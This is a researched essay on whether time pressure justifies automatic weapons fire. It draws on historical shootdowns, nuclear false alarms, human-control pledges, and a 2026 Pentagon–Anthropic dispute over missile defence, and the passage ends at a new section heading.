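The Stark's crew had known about the jet well before it fired. An American radar aircraft had reported it more than an hour earlier as "assumed friendly, assumed Iraqi", according to the official chronology that the Los Angeles Times (1987) summarised. The Stark began tracking it at 70 nautical miles (130 km). At 27 nautical miles (50 km), the crew noticed that the jet had switched on its radar, but judged that the pilot was searching and not preparing to fire. The first missile hit roughly three minutes later.

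The officer directing the ship's weapons was slow to notice the jet turn towards the ship. Somebody called for the captain but could not find him. According to a chronology from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional society for naval officers, the crew was radioing the pilot to ask who he was when he fired his second missile. They then put the Phalanx gun on standby. The lookout reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to the officer who needed it.

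The Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, said there had been no time to switch the Phalanx gun to automatic. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he explained that he normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at non-hostile low-flying aircraft. The gun may also have been faulty. Officials told the paper for *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* that it should have sounded an alarm even in manual, but the crew reported none. Brindel later blamed the ship's radars and electronics.

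The navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, concluded that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the Stark without the ship first taking a hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The inquiry blamed failures of command and accused Brindel of laxness.

The crew had more than an hour and spent it assuming that the jet was harmless, so more time would probably not have saved the ship. Better identification probably wouldn't have either, because they correctly identified the jet as Iraqi but misjudged what its pilot would do. Automatic mode might have helped, since Phalanx could then have fired at the missiles in their last few seconds of flight. But the gun stood at the stern and the ship's superstructure blocked part of its view forward, so the crew would probably have had to turn the ship as well. Brindel's reason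 for staying in manual was sound on an ordinary night in a crowded gulf. It became much weaker once an armed jet was 50 km away with its radar on, but nobody changed the setting.

After the attack, the navy gave its commanders in the Gulf revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding.

### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe wrote that the airliner was in the air for seven minutes, and that the ship's captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes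 to decide after he learned of the aircraft.

That is several times longer than the 63 seconds the illustrative ship has to respond to a subsonic missile. But Rogers's attention was more limited than his time. In the same minutes, he was fighting at least two groups of Iranian boats with one of his guns out of action, while his crew tracked an Iranian patrol plane and watched over a helicopter that the boats had already shot at.

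The misidentification began when an operator queried the aircraft's transponder by radio and saw a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The airliner never sent that code. The operator had left the query pointing at the airfield after the airliner took off, so the equipment may have picked up a different aircraft there. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room challenged the F-14 label.

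Other facts seemed to fit. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civilian airfield. The aircraft was 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure, flew 3 or 4 miles off the centre of its air corridor and did not answer the ship's warnings. The ship sent most of those warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

The last error was about altitude. Rogers received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a sailor began reporting that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. It was in fact climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired its missiles. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report. Aegis had recorded the correct altitude throughout, and investigators never found a satisfactory explanation for the false reports.

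So the person who made this decision had received a false report, although the ship's computer held accurate data. The illustrative ship's preset rule would not have triggered fire on the airliner, which was too high, at about 4,000 metres, and too slow, at 150 to 190 metres per second. But this does not support automatic fire in general, because officers who expected an attack by F-14s would have written a different rule, and a silent aircraft flying straight at the ship from a military airfield might well have matched it.

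Crowe concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably and that Iran bore the main responsibility, because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight. He doubted that the false altitude had determined Rogers's decision to fire. He also listed the "compression of time" among the problems Rogers could not control.

Crowe put too much of the blame on the shortage of time. The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat, though he was not in a gun battle. Crowe observed that Aegis loses much of its advantage when a ship is close to an airfield, and called this a matter of geography. But the Vincennes was there partly by choice. It had closed in on the boats, and Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that it had been inside Iranian waters.

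Another minute would have helped only if somebody had used it to compare the spoken report with the altitude on the screen. One of Crowe's recommendations was that the navy consider having the large display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which would have required no extra decision time.

### Patriot in 2003

On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq. Both airmen died. Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was heading for them. According to the British inquiry, published in 2004, they had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

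The inquiry found several faults in what led up to that minute. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world instead of the few that Iraq might have. The crew had trained on generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily ask anyone what else was in the sky. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed without warning the pilot.

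The inquiry also thought that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In this case, more time would have helped even if the crew had done nothing with it. The crew could not have known that, and waiting could have killed them if the Tornado had really been a missile. But the army could have assessed months beforehand how likely Iraq was to fire such a missile, and compared that with the number of friendly jets that would fly home past the battery.

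A person gave the order to fire at the Tornado, but nobody meant to fire when a Patriot system shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. The system had produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and because it was in automatic mode, it fired once an officer had ordered the launchers to ready. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. A mode that required an operator to approve the shot would very probably have saved him.

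Pilots already knew about the danger when, a day or so after the loss of the Tornado, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a radar because his equipment warned him that it was targeting him. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. The pilot had also made a quick decision based on a machine's warning.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, but it also blamed the poor quality of the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the lack of shared information between units. Even with two more minutes, a crew with the same equipment and no working data link might have learned little more.

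### Ten seconds near Tehran

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences waited for a counterattack. Iran did not close its airspace. A few hours later, Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran, and a Revolutionary Guards unit shot it down with a Tor short-range missile system, killing all 176 people on board.

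Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator had taken the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. According to a timeline from Iran's civil aviation authority, the unit fired about 40 seconds after it detected the aircraft. About halfway through that period, the operator tried to report the target, but the message never reached the command centre. The two figures may differ because Hajizadeh started counting after the failed call rather than at detection.

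The unit had moved during the night and had not realigned its equipment properly, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore appeared on the operator's screen as an object flying towards the city from the south-west.

Iranian procedure did not allow an operator to fire if a broken communications link kept him from getting permission. The operator fired anyway, and about half a minute later, with the target still on his screen, he fired again.

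Iran blamed the misalignment, the lost message and the operator's breach of procedure. Canada, which had lost dozens of citizens and residents on the flight, had its own team examine the evidence. The team found no sign that Iran had planned to shoot down the plane, but held senior Iranian officials responsible for leaving the airspace open and failing to manage an obvious risk.

More time could have saved the flight if the link had come back, but correct alignment would have been more likely to save it. It is harder to say whether a different mode would have helped, because the operator was already supposed to wait for consent and an automatic system would have used the same false bearings.

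All this evidence comes from Iran, which denied for three days that it had shot down the aircraft, and outsiders could not question the operator freely. The misalignment is also a convenient explanation for his superiors. Closing the airspace would have taken one telephone call, and the failure to do so is clear without relying on anyone's account of what happened in the operator's cabin.

### The last mile

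On 30 January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely, the closest call in the Red Sea fighting that became public. US officials told CNN that the ship destroyed the missile with its Phalanx gun. American ships had usually stopped such missiles at eight miles or more.

A missile travelling at 290 metres per second covers eight miles in about 44 seconds and one mile in less than 6, which is hardly enough time for an operator to identify an unknown object. If the gun was in automatic mode, as seems likely, somebody had made the human judgement earlier, when they decided that the night was dangerous enough to use that mode.

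The navy has not published what mode was in use, when the missile was detected or why it got so close. The crew may have fired longer-range interceptors that missed, or detected the missile late. The Gravely case is therefore good evidence that the gun can save a ship in the last few seconds, but we can learn little from it about how much time the crew had before that. The main difference from the Stark was that the Gravely's gun was ready.

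### The cruiser that fired at its own side

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for Houthi anti-ship missiles. The two airmen in one jet watched a missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet.

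The ships had been fighting off real drones and missiles that night, but almost everything that should have identified the jets was failing. Air Force Times (2025) reports that Link 16, the data network between ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had been breaking down for weeks, and according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. They thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage to let its own helicopter land, and restored the coverage only shortly before firing.

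Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the ship could shoot at anything "not positively identified as friendly", which is the rule under weapons free. He adds that its missile system will not fire at an aircraft that returns the correct friendly code. When the identification equipment failed, the crew lost that safeguard as well as the information the equipment provided.

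By his account, one operator had received a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. Another recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, though not insistently enough. Eyer wrote before the navy published its inquiry and relied on people he does not name, so these details are less certain than the official findings.

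The inquiry found that people across the carrier's group of ships had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). It called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". He had lost awareness of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that the investigators also criticised sailors for relying too much on information from the ship's technology.

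Some of the causes went back weeks. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier and had taken no part in planning that day's air strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training first in its summary, followed by a lack of "forceful backup", the navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake. The identification fault affected other ships too. The navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems.

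The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. In that minute, the strike group's lawyer noticed that a track identified as a missile was showing up as friendly, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the officer in charge of the watch on the carrier's staff gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. Investigators thought the admiral should have prevented the second shot.

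A supervisor who misses the first mistake cannot always prevent the second. On the Gettysburg, people controlled the weapons, and the crew still made the same mistake twice in about a minute while several senior officers had the authority to intervene. They also had a clear warning, but an operator watching a silent screen might not get one.

Better identification would have prevented the shooting. A different firing mode probably would not have, because the captain was already deciding for himself, and a computer given the same wrong identification might have fired sooner. More time might have helped if a working transponder signal or a louder colleague had got through in the meantime, but the inquiry's point was that the crew could have got the right answer in the time they had.

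### The war with Iran in 2026

There have already been cases of friendly fire in the current war, but none has an official timeline. On 1 March, Washington time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six airmen ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

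That wording suggested a missile battery on the ground. Later reporting, summarised in AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot instead. Air Data News notes that neither government had confirmed which aircraft or weapon was responsible. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that three men who say they flew the Iranian raid claimed on state television in June that their intrusion had caused the confusion. The men have an obvious reason to claim credit. In September, data from the US Congress's research service listed all three jets as lost to friendly fire (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação*).

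If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, the incident was one or more deliberate engagements and is weak evidence about automatic weapons. One pilot apparently hit three friendly aircraft, so the second and third shots matter as much as the first. Nobody has published how much time passed between the shots or whether anyone tried to stop him.

The explanation for another loss changed within two days. On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the coast of Oman, and the Pentagon at first thought an Iranian missile was the likely cause, according to Infokava's *US F-16 goes down near the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a roundup of press reports. Slayton (2026) reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that by 6 December CENTCOM's preliminary assessment was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The investigation has only begun, and it is not yet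 clear whether anything hit the jet.

### Would more time have helped?

The table leaves out the 2026 cases because nobody has published how long the people involved had.

| Case | Time | What started the firing | More time? | Different mode? | Better identification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | About 3 minutes after the jet's radar came on | Nothing fired | Probably no help | Possible help, if the ship had also turned | No help, since the crew thought the jet was Iraqi |
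| Vincennes, 1988 | Less than 5 minutes | Captain's order | Only with a check of the altitude | Unclear | Would have prevented it |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Crew's order | Probable help | Unlikely to help | Would have prevented it |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Not published | Computer, once the launchers were ready | Possible help | Very probable help | Would have prevented it |
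| Flight 752, 2020 | 10 seconds or about 40, depending on the account | Operator, against procedure | Possible help | Unclear | Would have prevented it |
| Gravely, 2024 | Under 6 seconds for the last mile | Phalanx, in an unpublished mode | Not needed | Not known | Not needed |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Enough, according to the inquiry | Captain's order | Possible help | Unlikely to help | Would have prevented it |

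The last column is weaker evidence than it seems, because a mistaken shooting is by definition a failure of identification. The correct information was often available nearby, which is more telling. The Vincennes had the right altitude in its computer, and people on the carrier knew that the Gettysburg's targets were friendly. In those two cases the crews needed a better way to get a known fact to the person deciding. Near Tehran and in Kuwait the operators were much more isolated, and a working link to headquarters would have helped them more than another minute at the screen.

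In four of the five mistaken shootings, a person gave the order, which weakens the assumption that a human decision protects friendly aircraft and airliners. The person giving the order usually started from a label that a machine or a colleague had supplied, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that such labels are hard to reject. The count does not show that people are more dangerous than automatic weapons, because crews fire at aircraft by hand far more often than they let the computer fire.

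People also tend to blame a lack of time before anyone has checked how much there was. Brindel said he had no time, but the inquiry found that his ship could have defended itself. Hajizadeh said there were ten seconds, but the official timeline shows four times as long. Both may have been honestly describing how the moment felt. A government should still check the recorded data before using such statements to justify automatic fire.

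How superiors treat a captain afterwards may also influence the next captain's decision. The US Navy removed the captain of the Stark, who had not fired. Crowe excused the captain of the Vincennes, who had fired at an airliner, and recommended withdrawing another officer's mild reprimand. An officer comparing the two cases would conclude that firing is safer for his career. The Gettysburg inquiry suggests the opposite, but it came 36 years after the Vincennes case and concerned an American jet.

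### The interceptions nobody investigates

Successful defences leave much less of a public record. A chart in the inquiry shows more than 200 attempted Houthi attacks on US Navy forces between October 2023 and the Gettysburg's mistake. By December 2026, American forces were intercepting about a dozen Iranian missiles or drones a day around the Strait of Hormuz, according to a US official quoted in reports that Infokava relays. Hardly any of these interceptions has a published timeline, and the armed forces do not say how many were automatic.

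There are ordinary reasons for this. A missile that falls into the sea doesn't lead to an inquiry, and an exact account would help the enemy plan the next attack. Official reports therefore cover the automatic mode mainly in connection with Lieutenant White's death, and a fair assessment would also count the crews it has saved.

Near misses and acts of restraint also go missing from the public record. The day before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, another American ship, USS Halsey, warned off an Iranian F-14 without firing. This is known from a single line in the inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown. The Gettysburg tracked a third friendly jet and did not fire at it, and the public knows this only because the cruiser had already hit one. If an operator stopped an automatic weapon just in time, there would probably be no public record of it.

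The danger depends on how many harmless aircraft are in the sky, so even a complete list of successful interceptions would not be enough to measure it. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 2003 war and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. It judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. That is an excellent record against missiles, but there were more than 4,500 coalition flights for each missile engaged.

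If Patriot had tracked every one of those flights and mistaken one in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. A commander could therefore take little comfort from a test showing 99.99% accuracy on friendly aircraft, even if the result was correct. In an area closed to friendly and civilian flights, the same weapon with the same error rate would almost never make that mistake, because there would be almost no such aircraft to misidentify.

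## Why is nuclear launch kept for people when missile interception is not?

The United States lets computers fire at incoming missiles but leaves the decision to launch nuclear missiles in response to the president. A president who wanted to launch before incoming missiles destroyed the American ones would have a few minutes to decide, about as long as the captain of the Vincennes had. The United States therefore does not treat a shortage of time as enough reason to let weapons fire automatically.

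### The president's share of thirty minutes

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timeline of a launch under attack. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer who became a leading researcher on nuclear command. His timeline assumes that Russia attacks with long-range missiles.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust |
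| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that North America is under threat |
| 4 to 9 | Officers notify the president and call advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The commander of US nuclear forces briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 22 | The president gives the order and proves their identity, the Pentagon transmits the order, and crews check it |
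| 22 to 27 | US missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president therefore gets about 7 of the first 27 minutes. Other estimates range from "at best 2-3 minutes" (Lewis, *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*) to at most 12 (NTI). The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it at less than 10. The estimates probably differ partly because analysts allow different amounts of time for ruling out a false alarm, which reduces the time left for the president.

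Deciding quickly can also mean deciding on less evidence. In Blair's timeline, the radars confirm the attack while the president is deliberating, so a president who decides in the eleventh minute may be relying on satellites alone.

Missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about half the time. If every step except the president's decision took as long as in Blair's timeline, officers would need 10 minutes to reach and brief the president, and the order would take 5 more to reach the silos and take effect. Those steps total 15 minutes, so the president would have no time to decide.

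This deadline applies mainly to missiles in silos. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, after the first warheads have landed. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that no rule requires a president to launch on warning, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that US forces could absorb a first attack and still respond. Waiting is still dangerous, because the attack could kill the president or cut the links to the submarines. But officials have doubted for decades that a president should have to hurry. A Carter administration critique published by the National Security Archive (2019) accepted that the president could decide within minutes but added that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

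### False alarms in 1979 and 1980

Warning officers have had a lot of practice in assessing alarms that turned out to be harmless. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes three levels of conference call for assessing a warning. None of the detections that officers assessed between January 1979 and June 1980 was an attack. In that period they held 147 first-level calls about detections that might have threatened North America, four second-level calls, which bring in more senior commanders, and no third-level calls, which bring in the president.

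On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow got into the live display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. Warning screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. Satellites and radars showed no sign of an attack, and the alert ended.

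The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defence secretary. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken by a phone call and heard that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. He believed that Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide, but he waited for confirmation before calling the president. In a second call, he heard that the number was 2,200. A minute before he planned to call Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive places these calls in November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

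That June alarm came from a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent other command posts a test message in which the number of attacking missiles was zero, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. At 2.25 in the morning, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within two minutes the duty controller had sent bomber crews to start their engines.

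Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts saw different numbers. At one point a Pentagon display indicated that 220 missiles had already landed. Officers still moved to a second-level call, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. They ended the alert 33 minutes after the first false reading, slightly longer than a real missile would have taken to arrive from Russia.

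The fault returned three days later while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little. Officers could see from the sensor data that nothing was coming, but kept following checklists written on the assumption that an attack might come at any moment.

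The senators were more reassured. They judged that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, because people had assessed the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. Defence Secretary Harold Brown also expressed confidence in the human safeguards in his memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), though he called the computer problem "very serious".

Both readings fit the evidence. People stopped the alarms from going further, but they did so in peacetime, and the false data were absurd. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that commanders might have done more than start engines if the alarm had come during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

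### Petrov's five missiles

In the Soviet case, the duty officer had less information to check the warning against. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he distrusted the new system and could not believe that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Soviet radars could not yet have detected missiles at that distance, and they detected none once the missiles should have been in range. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust.

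Petrov asked whether the reported attack made sense, which a rule based on satellite warnings could not have done. Claims that he single-handedly prevented a war go too far, because he could not have launched anything himself and much of the story rests on his own later interviews.

In all these alarms, the minutes were useful because people could check the warning against other information. The Americans compared a computer's output with the sensors, and Petrov compared a report with what he knew of nuclear strategy. However, these cases all ended well, and if somebody had misjudged a false alarm badly enough, there might be no surviving records of it.

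### Perimeter

The Soviet Union did automate part of its retaliation. In the 1980s it developed Perimeter, which Westerners often call the "Dead Hand", because it feared that an American first strike would kill its leaders before they could give an order.

According to the National Security Archive, Perimeter could act only under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit launch orders in flight to missiles in their silos. Perimeter was semi-automatic because a computer checked the conditions but, as far as outsiders know, people still had to launch the rockets. When Blair learned of it, he worried that launch orders depended on so few people and so much automation.

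It is uncertain how much choice those officers had. If their instructions were to launch whenever the conditions were met, they were there mainly to confirm that the equipment was working. Russia has not released the records that could settle this. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed, but the system's current design is secret.

Perimeter was a response to the possible loss of the Soviet leadership, and it could also reduce the need for speed. A leader who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was real, because retaliation would follow even if he died waiting. This advantage came with the risk that a fault, or an explosion with another cause, would satisfy the system's conditions by mistake. The United States addresses the same fear with submarine-based missiles and airborne command posts, so it has less need for such a system.

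### Promises of human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 policy paper on military AI, Britain also promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times.

The American pledge still stands, at least in part. In February 2026 a senior defence official said that a human remained in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*. This is narrower than the 2022 wording because it doesn't mention the information behind the decision, which is where the false alarms of 1980 began. In the same article, Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative said that the question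 is how far AI will influence the person who decides.

China joined in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that any decision to use nuclear weapons must stay under "human control". The White House statement, quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, is one sentence that doesn't define control or provide a way to check compliance. Two years later, it was unclear whether either country had acted on the agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

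Presidents Trump and Xi have since made broader statements. After they met in September 2026, the Chinese summary said that AI must stay under human control, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two men had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It is unclear whether shooting down a missile counts as a major operation. Tianjiao Jiang, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, wants the two countries to agree on a definition of human control so that they cannot use the term for different levels of automation, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

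Russia has made no comparable pledge on AI. On 19 November it joined the United States and China in a declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. The three countries also promised talks on nuclear risks, but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

American law contains little about machines and nuclear launch. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but it attached no penalty. A 2023 bill would have barred federal money for launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. Other bills concern which people must agree to a launch, and would restrict a president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Their sponsors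 generally accept that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to consult Congress.

### Golden Dome and the 90 seconds

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and one of the officials who review new autonomous weapons, argues that missile interception is different from nuclear launch. In March 2026 he described a hypothetical attack by a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States 90 seconds to respond. He said Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, would need automation because some of its interceptors would be in orbit, where stationing people to aim and fire them is impractical.

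According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael considered automatic fire in this case low risk because the interception would happen in space and the target would be an incoming weapon. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), he said AI might also have to tell a warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to use.

The whole flight from China to the American mainland, roughly 10,000 km, would take much longer than ninety seconds. A weapon travelling at five times the speed of sound, or 1.7 km per second, would take more than an hour and a half, and one averaging 6 km per second would take nearly half an hour.

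The figure could describe the start of the flight, while the rocket is still burning. Blair puts this phase at 4 to 7 minutes for a Russian ballistic missile, with detection after about 1 minute. If an interceptor in orbit needed 90 seconds to reach the missile, between 90 seconds and four and a half minutes would remain for a decision, minus the time the equipment needs. The interceptor's flight time is an assumption, but with it Michael's number is plausible for a fast-burning missile. The figure could also describe late detection near the target, since a weapon at five times the speed of sound covers about 150 km in 90 seconds, but satellites should normally give more warning than that.

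Michael's scenario combines the time pressure of the first few minutes of flight with the problem of telling warheads from decoys, which mostly arises later. A missile usually releases decoys after its engines burn out, and an intercontinental warhead then coasts for about 20 minutes. Software may still be much better than a person at telling a warhead from a balloon, but a person would often have time to approve the shot.

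He used the scenario in contract talks with Anthropic, which did not want the Pentagon to use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Accounts of the exchange conflict. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates it to early December 2025 and describes a question about hypersonic missiles, while the Philadelphia Inquirer dates it to January and says the question was about an intercontinental ballistic missile. In both accounts, people on the government's side said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon to contact the company if such an attack came.

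Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every draft of its proposed contract language had allowed missile defence. Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm his version. But on the podcast that SecurityWeek cited, he said Anthropic had offered an exception for the hypersonic missile, and complained that the Pentagon could not foresee every exception it might need over 20 years. Without a recording or a transcript, outsiders cannot tell what Amodei said.

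Both sides nevertheless say that Anthropic was willing to allow automated missile defence in some form. They disagreed about who should set the limits for other weapons and whether current AI is reliable enough for those weapons, and the 90 seconds matter little to either question.

### What a wrong shot costs

Nuclear forces themselves offer a useful comparison, because they treat some urgent steps very differently from others.

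| Step | If the alarm is false | Can people undo it? | Does waiting remove the option? | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting bomber engines, as in 1980 | Wasted fuel, and perhaps alarm in Moscow | Yes | Possibly, since the attack could destroy the bombers | A duty officer |
| Firing an interceptor | Usually a wasted interceptor, but possibly a harmless craft destroyed | Only if the interceptor can abort | Yes | An operator or preset rules |
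| Launching missiles from silos | Probably nuclear war | No | Possibly, since the attack could destroy the silos | The president |
| Launching missiles from submarines | Probably nuclear war | No | Usually not | The president |

Starting aircraft engines and launching silo missiles both have to happen before the attack lands. The air force let a duty officer order the engines started in under two minutes, on data it knew might be ambiguous, because the crews could switch them off again. Nobody can recall a silo missile after launch. The time pressure is similar in both cases, so the difference in who decides must come from the consequences of a mistake.

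Delay is also less harmful in a nuclear launch than in missile interception. An interceptor fired too late cannot save the city, but a president who waits can usually still retaliate from submarines. Retaliation does not stop warheads already in flight. Its main purpose is to deter an attack, and the threat of retaliation an hour later can still do that as long as the enemy believes it.

Whether a weapon is nuclear does not fully determine how much of its launch is automated. Safeguard, the largely automatic missile defence system from which Patriot inherited some of its logic, used nuclear-armed interceptors. Its designers evidently accepted more automation for nuclear explosions high above their own country than any American government has accepted for nuclear strikes on another country.

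Michael's claim of low risk is fair for a warhead coasting through space, where there are no airliners and few friendly objects. But a rocket that has been climbing for two minutes might be carrying a satellite or astronauts, or it might be a test. While its engines are burning, sensors can't reliably predict where it will come down. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in training, and one looked threatening enough that American officers held a second-level call. In July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched missile and reportedly gave the United States little notice. An automatic interceptor with a 90-second limit would have had to classify these launches without consulting anyone.

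Shooting down such a test could start a crisis even though the interceptor carried no nuclear weapon, because Chinese or Russian officers might mistake the interception for the start of an attack and would have only minutes to decide. In 1980 reporters asked whether an American alert could set off a chain reaction with the Soviet warning system. A US defence official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

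Commanders could reduce this danger by switching on automatic fire only in a crisis, or by limiting it to missiles that sensors have tracked long enough to predict where they will land. The second limit would rule out many of the early shots that Golden Dome needs orbiting interceptors to make. Advance notice of tests would weaken the defence much less. With a day's notice, people could set the system before launch to ignore the test rocket. In 2026 the United States proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, notify one another of ballistic missile launches, but they have not agreed.

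## Does the argument from speed justify automatic attack as well as defence?

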